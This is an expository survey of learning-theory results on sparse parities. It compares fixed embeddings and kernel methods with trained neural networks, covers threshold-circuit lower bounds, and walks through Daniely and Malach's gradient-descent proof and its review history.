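A threshold gate outputs 1 if a fixed weighted sum of its inputs reaches a certain value, and 0 otherwise. In a depth-2 threshold circuit, a layer of these gates reads the input and feeds one final gate. Suppose such a circuit, with s gates in its first layer, computes χ_S(x) from x and n bits that mark which positions are in S. Kamath and colleagues use a 2017 theorem of Josh Alman and Ryan Williams to point out that a small circuit of this kind would yield a small random embedding.

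Each first-layer gate adds up some bits from S and some from x, so it compares a number a that depends only on S with a number b that depends only on x. In binary, a is larger than b exactly when a has a 1 and b has a 0 at the first digit where they differ. The comparison is therefore a sum over digit positions, where the term for position i is 1 if a and b agree on all earlier digits and a has a 1 and b has a 0 at position i, and 0 otherwise.

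A random test can check whether the earlier digits agree using only t features. It assigns each possible string of digits one of t labels at random and compares the labels instead of the strings. Equal strings always pass, and different strings pass with probability 1/t. The test is a sum over the t labels, and each term is the product of a number that depends on S, which can serve as a weight, and a number that depends on x, which can serve as a feature. If the numbers being compared have m digits, the whole gate becomes a linear predictor with m·t features.

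The final gate takes a weighted sum of the first-layer gates, which is again linear in these features. There are s·m random tests, so all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − s·m/t. Choosing t = s·m/ε makes the chance of a wrong sign at most ε for each pair of S and x. The embedding has about s²·m²/ε features, which do not depend on S, and an expected error of at most ε on every target. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), threshold circuits never need integer weights larger than 2 to a power of order n log n, so the length m of the numbers is of order n log n.

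The same argument implies that if every embedding with a small constant error needed more than polynomially many features, then every depth-2 threshold circuit for the same problem would need more than polynomially many gates. Nobody has proved that any explicitly defined function needs that many gates when both layers can have arbitrary weights. Even a proof that parities need n^6 features would improve on known results, because it would imply a lower bound of about n² gates, up to logarithmic factors. The best published bound for a function computable in polynomial time is about n^1.5 gates, from *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (Kane and Williams, 2015).

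For parities, the function is the inner product modulo 2 of the string marking S and the string x. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* cites only a linear lower bound on the number of gates needed to compute it. Exponential lower bounds for depth-2 threshold circuits are known only when the weights in at least one layer are polynomially bounded.

Progress since 2020 has been small compared with what the question requires. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised the best lower bound on the number of gates from n^(2−ε), which had stood for about a decade, to n^(2.5−ε) for every ε > 0. The hard function is in E^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle, so it is much less explicit than a parity. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR*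 (Nag, 2026) proved a nearly cubic lower bound on the number of connections for a function in the same class.

The many theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 do not seem to have changed this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues an internal OpenAI model's results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields, lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and new bounds for depth-three circuits. As of October 7, none of the titles in it concerned depth-2 threshold circuits or sign-rank.

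### The open question about hinge loss

Because of this obstacle, Kamath and colleagues ask whether one can prove a lower bound on the number of features for hinge loss instead, in terms of the number of nearly uncorrelated targets. For k-parities, the number of such targets is at least C(n,k). No answer appears to have been published.

The projection argument does not work for hinge loss, because an output far beyond the correct label incurs no loss. Malach and colleagues, in their work on approximation and learnability, handle large outputs by cutting off the prediction at −1 and 1. If g(x) is the cut-off prediction, the hinge loss is always at least 1 − y·g(x). By Bessel's inequality, any one such g correlates with few parities. But each choice of weights on a fixed embedding gives a different g, and these functions no longer lie in an N-dimensional space, because cutting off outputs is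 not a linear operation. N therefore does not limit how many parities they can match between them.

The circuit construction is also less of an obstacle here. Its random tests occasionally fail, which can produce a wrong output as large as the final gate's weights allow. This adds only one mistake to the 0–1 error, but the hinge loss grows with the size of the wrong output. A small circuit therefore gives a small embedding with low hinge loss only if the final gate's weights are also small, and strong lower bounds are already known for such circuits.

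The norm bound for hinge loss does not answer the question either, because the known result only shows that a small norm allows a low dimension, not the converse. Suppose a predictor has feature vectors of length at most 1 and weights of length at most B, in any number of dimensions. We can multiply both the features and the weights by the same random matrix with D rows and independent Gaussian entries of mean 0 and variance 1/D, a kind of random projection that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss introduced in 1984. The inner product of the two new vectors equals the old prediction on average, with a standard deviation of at most B·√(2/D). The hinge loss never changes by more than the prediction does, so its expected increase is also at most B·√(2/D).

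About 2B²/η² random dimensions therefore preserve the loss to within η. For example, a kernel predictor with infinitely many features and B = 10 can be reduced to 20,000 features while raising the expected hinge loss by at most 0.1. Earlier versions of the result preserved every prediction for every target, which required more dimensions by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs and targets. Kamath and colleagues remove that factor by requiring only that the average error be small.

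So a small norm implies a small dimension, and any lower bound on dimension gives a lower bound on norm. The converse fails because a predictor with few features can have very large weights. A proof that parities need many features for hinge loss would also have to rule out those predictors.

### How many examples a kernel method needs

The dimension bound also limits what a kernel method can learn from a given number of examples, even when its embedding has infinitely many features. Suppose training minimizes the loss on m examples plus a penalty on the Euclidean length of w. Any part of w orthogonal to all of Ψ(x_1), …, Ψ(x_m) adds to the length without affecting a single training prediction, so the best w has no such part. It is a combination of these m vectors, and the learned predictor has the form

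f(x) = Σ α_i·K(x_i, x), summed over i = 1, …, m.

This is the representer theorem. The functions K(x_i, x) act as m features, and only the coefficients α_i depend on the labels. With uniform inputs, the training strings contain no information about S, so these features form a fixed embedding of dimension at most m. The projection bound then gives

average over S of the squared loss after training ≥ 1 − m/C(n,k).

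For n = 30 and k = 4, any such method needs at least 13,703 examples to reach an average squared loss of 0.5, whatever kernel it uses. Search can usually determine S from about 25 random examples. For n = 100 and k = 10, the kernel method needs more than 8 trillion examples, and search needs about 54.

The dimension argument shows that, for squared loss, training cannot succeed with fewer examples, whereas the norm bound only limits how strong the usual guarantee can be. Kamath and colleagues note that the dimension argument applies to several common training rules, including minimizing the norm subject to fitting the data exactly. It also applies to gradient descent started from w = 0, because every step adds multiples of the training examples' feature vectors.

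For classification error, the same reasoning shows that the number of examples must be at least the dimension of the best embedding, but the proven minimum is only linear in n. To learn which single bit determines the label, a kernel method needs a number of examples proportional to n, while a direct search needs about log n. The gap in examples is exponential, but it does not make the kernel method slow, because reading one input already takes n steps.

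The representer theorem depends on measuring w by its Euclidean length, so this bound, like the norm bound, does not cover methods that limit the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. For example, a method could use all 27,405 of the 4-parities of 30 bits as features and choose the weights with the smallest ℓ1 norm that reproduce the training labels exactly. Putting weight 1 on the correct parity and 0 on the rest gives an ℓ1 norm of 1, and no predictor with a smaller ℓ1 norm can output 1 or −1. Any other solution with norm 1 must use only parities that agree with all the training labels or disagree with all of them, since otherwise some terms would cancel.

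After 25 random examples, the chance that any wrong parity still meets this condition is less than 0.2%, so the method almost always finds the correct one. With the same features and examples, minimizing the Euclidean length spreads the weight over thousands of parities, and the average squared loss is at least 0.999.

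## How a small network computes a sparse parity

Fixed embeddings need so many features because the same features have to work for every possible S. If the features can depend on S, about k of them are enough, however long the string is. The features of a one-hidden-layer network can depend on S because training adjusts the weights inside its hidden units.

### A zigzag in one sum

Let s be the sum of the relevant bits. If m of the k relevant bits are −1, then s = k − 2m and the parity is (−1)^m. The label therefore depends on the string only through s. As s rises from −k to k in steps of 2, the label alternates between 1 and −1, so a network only has to compute a zigzag function of s. For k = 3, one such function is

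χ_S(x) = −1 + (s + 3)₊ − 2(s + 1)₊ + 2(s − 1)₊,

where (z)₊ = max(z, 0) is the ReLU.

| Relevant bits equal to −1 | s | (s + 3)₊ | −2(s + 1)₊ | 2(s − 1)₊ | Total, including the −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | −8 | 4 | 1 |

Each ReLU term bends the graph at one point. The first makes it rise from s = −3 with slope 1, the second changes the slope to −1 at s = −1, and the third changes it back to 1 at s = 1. The function takes other values between these points, but s is never between them.

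A network with four hidden units can compute this function. Three of the units have weight 1 on each of the three relevant bits and 0 on all the others. Their biases are 3, 1 and −1, and their output weights are 1, −2 and 2. The fourth unit has no input weights, a bias of 1 and an output weight of −1, so it adds a constant −1 to the output. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) gives a slightly different four-unit network for the same function.

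The pattern continues for any k:

χ_S(x) = (−1)^k + Σ c_j·(s + k − 2j)₊, summed over j = 0, …, k − 1,

with c_0 = (−1)^(k−1) and c_j = 2·(−1)^(k−1+j) for the other terms. This takes k units and a constant, or k + 1 units in all. For n = 100 and k = 10, a network with 11 units has 1,122 parameters, and some setting of them represents each of the 1.73 × 10^13 possible parities. A fixed embedding needs at least 8.7 trillion features to reach an average squared loss of 0.5 on the same parities.

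The weights are small too. The input weights are 0 or 1, the biases are at most k in absolute value, and the output weights are at most 2 in absolute value. The full parameter vector has Euclidean norm √(k(k + 1)(k + 2)/3 + 4k − 1), which is about 5.6 for k = 3 and 22 for k = 10. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) call the construction folklore and prove a version with k + 1 units and a norm of at most 6k^(3/2). Neither the exact norm nor their bound depends on n.

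### Whether fewer units or smaller weights would do

A network whose units all use the same weighted sum of the inputs needs at least k − 1 ReLU units to compute a parity of k bits. This follows from an argument in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* (Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford, 2022). Every relevant bit must have a nonzero weight, because flipping it changes the label. If we start with each relevant bit set to the sign opposite to its weight and flip these bits one at a time, each of the k flips raises the sum and reverses the parity. The output must therefore change sign k times as the sum increases, which requires at least k − 1 bends, and each ReLU unit adds at most one.

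Units that use different sums might do better, but how much better is a hard question even for threshold gates, which output only 0 or 1. Two strings that differ in one relevant bit have different parities, so at least one gate must change its output between them. These pairs correspond to the edges of the k-dimensional cube, so the gates' boundaries must together slice every edge. Sauermann and Xu (2025), in *Improved lower bound for hypercube edge slicing*, report that the question of how many hyperplanes this takes is more than 50 years old and that the conjectured answer is of order k. When all the weights are non-negative, at least k gates are necessary. Otherwise slightly fewer can slice the cube. For example, *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (2026) gives 8 hyperplanes that slice all 5,120 edges of the 10-dimensional cube. Slicing every edge is necessary for computing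 parity but may not be sufficient. The argument does not cover ReLU units, whose output can change between two strings on the same side of the threshold.

Using different sums allows smaller weights. Ardeshir and colleagues measure the size of the weights by rescaling each unit so that its input weights have length 1, then adding up the absolute values of the output weights, ignoring any part of the output that is linear in x. For the parity of all k bits of a string, this measure is at least k^(3/2)/(2√2) for a function of a single sum, even with errors of up to 1/2 in each output. Averaging over many sums reduces it to the order of k.

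For even k, the construction starts from any string w of k signs. All strings x that agree with w in exactly half their positions have the same parity, so a single bump-shaped function of ⟨w, x⟩ can give the right label on those strings and 0 on the rest. Every x agrees in exactly half its positions with the same fraction of all possible w, about 1/√k, so averaging the bumps over every w and scaling up the result gives the parity exactly. This takes exponentially many units, but a random selection using on the order of k^(3/2) units gives a good approximation.

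So a penalty on large weights does not necessarily favour the zigzag, and training does not seem to find the smallest network either. Merrill and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 ReLU units on 1,000 examples with n = 40 and k = 3, then removed the units with the smallest input weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Six units remained in three of the runs and eight in the other two. Eight units are enough for each to detect one pattern of the three relevant bits, and Merrill and colleagues also construct a version with six. They suspect that the trained networks use some variant of these, but they inferred this from the number of units.

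*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves a sharper result for the activation z^k. When such a network has at least 2^(k−1) units and the largest possible margin for its norm, every active unit has weights of equal size on the relevant bits and 0 on the others. The signs of the weights can differ between units, so the units need not all compute s.

### What is left to learn once the units depend on s

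If the hidden units already compute the k ReLU terms and the constant, only the k + 1 output weights remain to be trained. This is a convex problem whose size does not depend on n.

For k = 10, the network's correct output weights have norm B = 6.2 and its feature vectors have length at most R = 39.3, so B·R is about 242. By the norm bound, a fixed embedding with n = 100 needs B·R to be at least 4.16 million to reach zero loss on every parity. The number of examples in the usual norm-based guarantee grows with (B·R)², which is about 59,000 for the network and at least 1.7 × 10^13 for the fixed embedding.

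This does not contradict the lower bounds, because the features depend on S. They work perfectly for χ_S, but any other k-parity χ_T includes at least one bit that none of them depends on. As in the proof about perceptrons, every predictor built from them therefore has correlation 0 with χ_T and a hinge loss of at least 1 on it. A network can use these features only because it learns them from the labels.

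Proofs that networks learn parities often follow this division. An early gradient step makes some hidden units depend almost entirely on s, by a mechanism that varies with the input distribution. Finding the output weights is then a nearly linear problem. The proof by Barak and colleagues covers even k, and its useful units are close to (s/(2k) + b_i)₊ for evenly spaced biases b_i. The proof combines these units using output weights of at most 8k each, with total norm at most 8k√k, to produce 2·χ_S(x) instead of χ_S(x). The factor of 2 allows small errors in the units without raising the hinge loss.

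The explicit weights in that proof have two small errors. They use k units with no constant, which leaves out the last bend of the zigzag, at s = k − 2, and their signs are reversed. Adding the missing unit and reversing the signs gives the intended function, and the norm is still below 8k√k.

Daniely and Malach make the norm of the output weights even smaller by using many units. If m units compute nearly the same feature, dividing an output weight u equally among them leaves the output almost unchanged but reduces that weight's contribution to the norm from u to u/√m. In their proof, the network has 2q units and the norm of the output weights is at most a constant times k^5/√q, a bound that shrinks as the network widens.

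### One unit for every parity

With a different activation function, a single unit is enough:

χ_S(x) = cos(π(k − s)/2).

Since k − s = 2m, the right-hand side is cos(πm), which is (−1)^m. The unit has a weight of size π/2 on each relevant bit and 0 on the others. Flipping a relevant bit changes s by 2, which shifts the cosine by half a period and reverses its sign. A triangular wave with period 4 in s works equally well, and either activation works for every k with only a change of bias. Barak and colleagues also test a zigzag with just enough bends for one value of k. These activations save units because they already contain the bends that would otherwise take k ReLU units.

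Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove a similar gap for adding m digits modulo p, which is the parity of all m bits when p = 2. Their networks receive only how many times each digit occurs. A network with two sine units and biases gives the correct answer for every m, whereas a ReLU network without biases needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) units for a given m.

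### Representing a parity and finding S

The single cosine unit shows why a function can be easy to represent but hard to find. Let the unit have arbitrary weights w_i and the best possible bias. Under uniform inputs the bits are independent, so its correlation with the parity splits into one factor per bit:

correlation = ∏ |sin w_i| over i in S × ∏ |cos w_i| over i not in S.

With the correct weights, every factor is 1. Moving one weight of π/2 from a relevant bit to an irrelevant one makes two factors 0, so a nearly correct guess again has no correlation with the label. A learner with no information about S might start with equal weights on all the bits. For n = 100 and k = 10, the best common weight has sin² w = 0.1, which gives a correlation of about 9 × 10^−8. Although the network can represent the parity exactly, its loss at this starting point is almost the same as that of a network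 that always outputs 0.

A network with a flexible activation can also fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new inputs. Huang and Li point out that the sign of sin(ax), with a single adjustable number a, can reproduce every possible labelling of arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers. They also prove that when the inputs are bounded, a number of examples roughly proportional to p times the number of units is enough to guarantee generalization.

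Networks can learn small cases despite the weak signal at the start of training. Barak and colleagues succeeded in training single sinusoidal units with n up to 30 and k up to 4. They also trained ReLU networks with exactly k hidden units, but these succeeded reliably only with batches of at least 16 examples. Networks with 10 or more units could learn even from one example at a time. The extra units therefore helped with training, although k units are enough to compute the parity.

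*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* quantifies the difference between representing a parity and discovering one, for learners that receive gradients only to within a tolerance τ and leave their hidden units unchanged when every gradient appears to be 0. A network needs only on the order of k units to represent a known parity. To discover an unknown one, the outputs of its initial hidden units must vary in at least on the order of n^(k−2)·τ² independent directions, so having many units is not enough if they compute nearly the same thing.

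Papers that prove training fails usually begin by showing that the network can represent the target, since otherwise the failure would be trivial. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) shows this with about 3n/2 ReLU units in groups of three. Each group makes a bump at one even count of the relevant bits. Shoshani and Shamir use their (k + 1)-unit construction for the same purpose, and then prove that a noisy form of gradient descent makes almost no progress on parities of many bits.

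## How gradient descent finds the bits when the inputs give a linear clue

A network with k + 1 hidden units can represent any k-parity, but training still has to find S. Daniely and Malach proved that gradient descent finds it under an input distribution where each relevant bit is individually correlated with the label.

### The input distribution

Half of the input strings are uniformly random. In the other half, the clue strings, the k relevant bits all have the same sign, + or − with equal probability, and the irrelevant bits are uniformly random. The label is χ_S(x) in both halves, and k is odd. For k = 3, the relevant bits are all + in 5/16 of the inputs and all − in another 5/16, and each of the six mixed patterns occurs in 1/16.

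Because k is odd, every relevant bit of a clue string equals the label. On uniform strings, no single bit is correlated with the label. Over all the inputs, a relevant bit therefore has correlation 1/2 with the label, so it agrees with the label three-quarters of the time, and an irrelevant bit has correlation 0. If k were even, every clue string would have the label +1, and the relevant bits would have no correlation with the label.

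This makes S easy to find without a network. One can estimate each bit's correlation with the label and keep the bits whose estimate is above 1/4. For n = 100, about 300 examples are enough to classify all the bits correctly with 99% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality.

Even when S is known, the label is not a linear function of the bits. A predictor that outputs one relevant bit has a hinge loss of 0 on the clue strings and an average of 1 on the uniform strings, so its overall loss is 1/2. Daniely and Malach's Theorem 1 shows that a fixed embedding cannot get far below 1/2 for every S without exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. To do better, a predictor has to compute the parity on the uniform half too.

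### The network and the first step

The network has 2q hidden units with the ReLU6 activation, σ(z) = min(max(z, 0), 6), which is a ReLU that stops rising at 6. Each unit computes

σ(⟨w, x⟩/√n + b).

Dividing by √n is equivalent to Daniely and Malach's convention of using input bits of ±1/√n. Each hidden weight starts at −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the bias starts at 1/(8k), and the output weight u is drawn uniformly between −n/k and n/k.

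The units come in pairs whose contributions are supposed to cancel, so that the network's output starts at 0. In the paper, the second unit of each pair has the opposite hidden weights, bias and output weight from the first, so the pairs do not cancel. If the first unit has input z and output weight u, the pair contributes u·(σ(z) − σ(−z)), which is u·z whenever z lies between −6 and 6. Copying the hidden weights and bias and reversing only the output weight fixes this, and a later extension of the result, *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022), uses that initialization. The rest of the proof still works because it relies on the output being 0 and on the first unit of each pair.

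Training minimizes the average hinge loss plus λ times the sum of the squares of all the hidden and output weights. The gradient is the exact population gradient, averaged over the whole input distribution. The first step has learning rate 1 and λ = 1/2. The gradient of the penalty with respect to a weight w_j is then exactly w_j, so the step subtracts the whole starting weight. What is left comes from the hinge loss:

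new w_j = (u/√n)·E[y·x_j·σ′].

Here y is the label, and σ′ is 1 when the unit is active (its own input is between 0 and 6) and 0 otherwise. The new weight on a bit is therefore proportional to the bit's correlation with the label over the inputs on which the unit was active. The step replaces the output weights in the same way, and the new ones are at most k/√n in size.

One of the paper's reviewers asked how sensitive the argument is to this choice of λ. It is very sensitive when the starting weights are as large as the paper's. They contribute about 0.8 to a unit's input on a typical string, whereas the learned weights contribute at most about 1/4 and the bias is 1/(8k), or 0.018 for k = 7. If the penalty removed only 90% of the starting weights, the rest would still contribute about 0.08, several times the bias. Smaller starting weights would make the exact value of λ less important. Daniely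 and Malach told the reviewers that they had added the penalty to simplify the analysis and expected similar results without it.

### Theorem 2

After the first step, gradient descent trains both layers for T more steps with a learning rate of k²/(T√q) and λ at most k/n. Theorem 2 of Daniely and Malach applies when n is large enough, k is at least 7 and at most a constant times n^(1/10), and q is at least a constant times k^7·log(k/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the network at some step satisfies

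0–1 error ≤ average hinge loss ≤ C·(k^10/q + k^8/√q + qk/√n + k²√q/T),

where C is a constant. The guarantee covers the best step and not necessarily the last one, but since the learner can compute the loss at each step, it can keep the best network.

### Why some units come to depend on the sum of the relevant bits

For a relevant bit, y·x_j is 1 on every clue string and averages 0 on the uniform strings. A unit is active on about half of all inputs. If its activity were independent of the relevant bits, E[y·x_j·σ′] would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for each such bit.

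It is nearly independent when n is large. Together the relevant bits can change a unit's input by at most k/√n in either direction, so they decide whether the unit is active only if the irrelevant bits bring its input very close to 0 or 6. The Littlewood–Offord inequality, which limits how often a random sum of signs falls in a short interval, shows that this happens on a share of inputs of order k/√n at most. (The printed proof takes the correlation of a relevant bit with the label to be 1 instead of 1/2, which affects only the constants.)

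The irrelevant weights must also become small, and the proof treats the two halves of the distribution separately. On uniform strings, E[y·x_j·σ′] is the Fourier coefficient on S of the function x_j·σ′. By Bessel's inequality, which also limits fixed embeddings, this coefficient has an average size of at most 1/√C(n−1, k) over all sets S of k bits that leave out j. In the proof, S is fixed and the unit is random, but the starting weights have the same distribution for every bit, so permuting the bits turns the average over sets into an average over units. For the true S, a typical unit therefore has a tiny coefficient on each irrelevant bit, and uniform strings barely disturb the network's first step.

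These coefficients have to be small for all n − k irrelevant bits at once, even after multiplication by an output weight as large as n/k. The theorem requires k ≥ 7 because 1/√C(n−1, k) is too large for this argument when k is smaller, although parities of fewer bits are not harder to learn.

The clue strings give no gradient to a unit's bias or its weights on irrelevant bits if its starting weights on the relevant bits add up to 0. In that case, flipping all the relevant bits of a clue string reverses the label but leaves the unit's input unchanged, so the two strings' contributions cancel. For k = 7, about 18% of units start with such weights. The starting weights include 0 as well as −1 and 1 because an odd number of weights of size 1 cannot add up to 0.

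The condition matters mainly because of the bias. If a unit's starting weights on the relevant bits add up to 1, the unit is active slightly more often when the label is +1. Multiplying this small difference by an output weight of order n/k changes the bias by far more than its starting value. The unit's bend moves to about s = −√n, where s is the sum of the relevant bits. Since s is never below −k, the unit becomes either a linear function of s or a constant, and neither helps much in building a zigzag.

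A unit that meets all the conditions has nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and nearly 0 on the others. Let v = uk/n, which is uniform between −1 and 1. After the first step, the unit's output is approximately

(1/(8k))·(1 + 2vs)₊.

The random output weight v is now the slope of a function of s that bends at s = −1/(2v). For example, v = −1/2, −1/6 and −1/14 put the bend at s = 1, 3 and 7, respectively. The outputs of these units are well below 6, so the upper limit of the ReLU6 does not affect them. That limit is useful in the proof because it bounds how fast the output weights can change later.

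### Combining the units into the parity

Suppose that a unit bends at an odd number r between −k and k. Multiplying its output by 8k·|r| gives (r − s)₊ if r is positive and (s + |r|)₊ if r is negative. There are k + 1 such functions, and together they can form the zigzag that equals the parity. For k = 3,

χ_S(x) = −(3/2)·(3 − s)₊ + 2·(1 − s)₊ − 2·(s + 1)₊ + (3/2)·(s + 3)₊.

At s = 3 the four terms are 0, 0, −8 and 9, which add up to 1. At s = 1 they are −3, 0, −4 and 6, which add up to −1. For larger k, the two outer coefficients have size 1/2 or 3/2 and all the others have size 2. The paper's coefficients, with sizes 1, 2 and 2.5, do not produce the parity; at k = 3 and s = 3 they give 4 instead of 1. The correct coefficients have size at most 2, so the paper's bounds still hold up to constants.

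The network needs units that bend close to each of the k + 1 values, but the bends of suitable units are spread unevenly. Half of these units bend between −1 and 1, and only one in 2k bends outside the range from −k to k. Bends near k and −k are the rarest because they require v to be in a narrow range near 0. The proof shows that, with probability at least 1/(1120·k^3.5), a random unit has suitable hidden weights and a bend accurate enough for a given r. For k = 7, this bound is about one in a million.

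The network must therefore be wide enough to contain many units of each kind by chance. Daniely and Malach use Hoeffding's inequality to show that 2·1120²·k^7·log((k + 1)/δ) pairs are enough, which is about 14 trillion when k = 7 and δ = 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it ignores how rare these units are. A Chernoff bound accounts for this and reduces the requirement to about 54 million pairs and the power of k from 7 to 3.5. This would not make the theorem much more practical, because its error bound requires a far larger width.

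When there are enough units of each kind, dividing each coefficient equally among the units that share a bend gives an output within 1/2 of the label on every input. Doubling the output weights makes every prediction correct with a margin of at least 1, so the hinge loss is 0 on all strings, uniform or not. The vector of these output weights, u*, has length at most a constant times k^5/√q.

### Training both layers after the first step

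Although u* exists, gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach it, because both layers keep training and the features change at every step.

The proof handles this with online convex optimization, which concerns a learner facing a new convex function at each step. Let f_t(u) be the loss, including the penalty on the output weights, that the network would have at step t with output weights u and its current hidden units. Each f_t is convex, even though the loss as a function of all the parameters is not. For gradient descent with learning rate η, starting from u_1, the inequality in the paper is

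average f_t(u_t) ≤ average f_t(u*) + ‖u*‖²/(2ηT) + ‖u_1‖·G + η·G₂,

where G is the average length of the gradients and G₂ is the average of their squared lengths. Gradient descent thus does almost as well, on average, as if it had used u* throughout.

The proof must still show that u* is good for every f_t, not only for the hidden units produced by the first step. The gradient for a hidden unit is proportional to its output weight. The output weights are small after the first step, and the ReLU6 limits their growth to at most 6η per step. With η = k²/(T√q), the hidden weights move so little over all T steps that the loss of u* increases by at most a constant times k^6/√q + k^8/q. The average loss over the T steps is therefore small, and at least one step has a loss no greater than the average.

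This part of the proof resembles the tangent-kernel analyses that Daniely and Malach wanted to go beyond, because its features are almost fixed. Unlike in those analyses, the features come from the first gradient step and depend on S.

### What the error bound requires

Each term in the error bound sets a minimum for one of the quantities. The table ignores constants, and ε is the loss that each term may contribute.

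| Term | Main origin | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| k^10/q | Penalty on the output weights u* | q ≥ k^10/ε |
| k^8/√q | Distance from 0 to u*, given the small learning rate | q ≥ k^16/ε² |
| qk/√n | Output weights left by the first step | n ≥ k²q²/ε² |
| k²√q/T | Size of the steps | T ≥ k²√q/ε |

Substituting the smallest allowed q into the last two rows gives n ≥ k^34/ε^6 and T ≥ k^10/ε². For k = 7 and ε = 0.1, with every constant set to 1, the network needs about 3 × 10^15 pairs of units, 3 × 10^10 steps and inputs of 5 × 10^34 bits. The theorem therefore describes how the requirements grow, but gives no guarantee for any network that a computer could run.

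The corollary in the published version has somewhat smaller requirements, with q of order k^16/ε and n of order k^34/ε^4, up to logarithms. But with that width, k^8/√q is about √ε, so the theorem guarantees a loss of order √ε rather than ε. The corollary's qualitative claim still holds, because the requirements remain polynomial in k and 1/ε.

The bound improves as irrelevant bits are added because the relevant bits then have less influence on whether a unit starts out active, and the output weights left by the first step are smaller. A reviewer asked whether the term qk/√n is fundamental and noted that the usual inequality for online gradient descent has no term like ‖u_1‖·G. That inequality depends instead on the squared distance between u_1 and u*, and using it here would replace qk/√n with a term of order q^1.5/n. The requirement on n would fall to about k^24/ε^4. This is still enormous,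 but the reduction shows that the exponent 34 comes from the method of proof.

The theorem also assumes exact gradients, which for a general distribution would require averaging over all 2^n strings. With a batch of m examples, each estimated correlation has an error of about 1/√m, and these errors add up across the irrelevant bits. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for finite samples in which some labels may be wrong. It keeps the same input distribution but uses squared loss, trains the hidden layer before the output layer and starts every hidden weight at 0. The biases take every whole-number value from −(n + 1) to n + 1.

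With these starting values, no unit depends on a lucky random draw. Without label noise, one step of size 2 turns each relevant bit's correlation of 1/2 into a weight of 1 and leaves the irrelevant weights near 0. The active units then compute s plus a whole number, so 4n + 6 units are enough. The number of examples and steps is of order n^9/ε³, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that grows with the noise. The theorem covers parities of every size, but when k is even, the relevant bits have no correlation with the label under this distribution, so the first step would not find them.

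### In what sense the gap is exponential

The meta-reviewer of Daniely and Malach's paper suggested stating the result for one explicit choice of sizes and tried q = k^18 and n ≥ k^40, which makes the bound about 1/k. With n = k^40, the width is roughly n^0.45, and the last term of the bound requires about k^12 steps, or n^0.3. The network's size and training time are therefore polynomial in n, while by Theorem 1 a fixed embedding needs √N·B of order 2^k to get its loss well below 1/2.

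The gap is exponential in k, but k is only n^(1/40) in this example, so the requirement for fixed embeddings grows faster than any power of n but much more slowly than 2^n. If k stays constant as n grows, an embedding that contains every k-parity has about n^k features, which is polynomial in n. The network still has an advantage in that case, because q and T depend on k, ε and δ but not on n.

With the published lower bound, the constants hide the gap between neural networks and linear predictors over fixed features when k is small. For k = 7, Theorem 1 allows a loss of 0.1 once √N·B reaches about 72, while Theorem 2 requires quadrillions of units. The direct bound from Bessel's inequality is more informative. With 7 relevant bits out of 5 × 10^34, a fixed embedding must have B·R greater than 10^119, where R is the length of the longest feature vector.

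Both theorems concern the hinge loss, so the gap does not show that a fixed embedding must misclassify many inputs.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Daniely and Malach tested the comparison on images instead of strings of bits. Each input was a strip of k handwritten digits chosen at random from the MNIST dataset, and the label was whether their sum was even or odd. They trained four models for 20 epochs, using the AdaDelta optimizer and batches of 128:

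- a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 512 units;
- a similar network held in the tangent-kernel regime;
- a model with 512 random ReLU features, in which only the output layer was trained;
- a model with 512 random Gaussian features, which approximates a Gaussian kernel.

A ReLU's output is its input multiplied by a gate that is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. To hold the second network in the tangent-kernel regime, they kept each unit's gate for each image at its starting value and trained only the weights that the gate multiplies.

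With one digit, all four models performed similarly, and the ReLU network was slightly ahead. With three digits, the ReLU network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the others did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The experiment supports the general claim that training the features helps, but it does not test the mechanism in Theorem 2. Every digit in the strip is relevant, so there is no hidden set to find. The digits are also chosen independently, and about half of all digits are odd, so whether one digit is odd is almost uncorrelated with the parity of all three, and the linear clue that the proof relies on is missing. Much of the difficulty is probably in recognizing the digits from their pixels, which the theorem does not cover. The paper has no experiment on the distribution for which the theorem holds.

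### The objection that the distribution is tailored to the target

The NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of Daniely and Malach's paper were positive, but several questioned the inputs. One called the example "obviously contrived", though they thought it might still hold useful insights. Another thought the main weakness was that the input distribution depends on S, and could not think of a real case where that would happen. The distribution depends on S because the clue strings single out exactly the bits that the learner has to find.

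In their reply, Daniely and Malach said that similar techniques should work for more general distributions. They relied on gradient descent driving the irrelevant weights towards 0, which also happens elsewhere. They had chosen this distribution to keep the analysis simple, and it was enough to separate networks from linear methods. The published version adds that uniform inputs would be more natural, but parities on uniform inputs are known to be hard for gradient-based algorithms, so they needed an easier distribution. The second reviewer accepted this reason but still found the gap between the theory and the digit experiment rather large.

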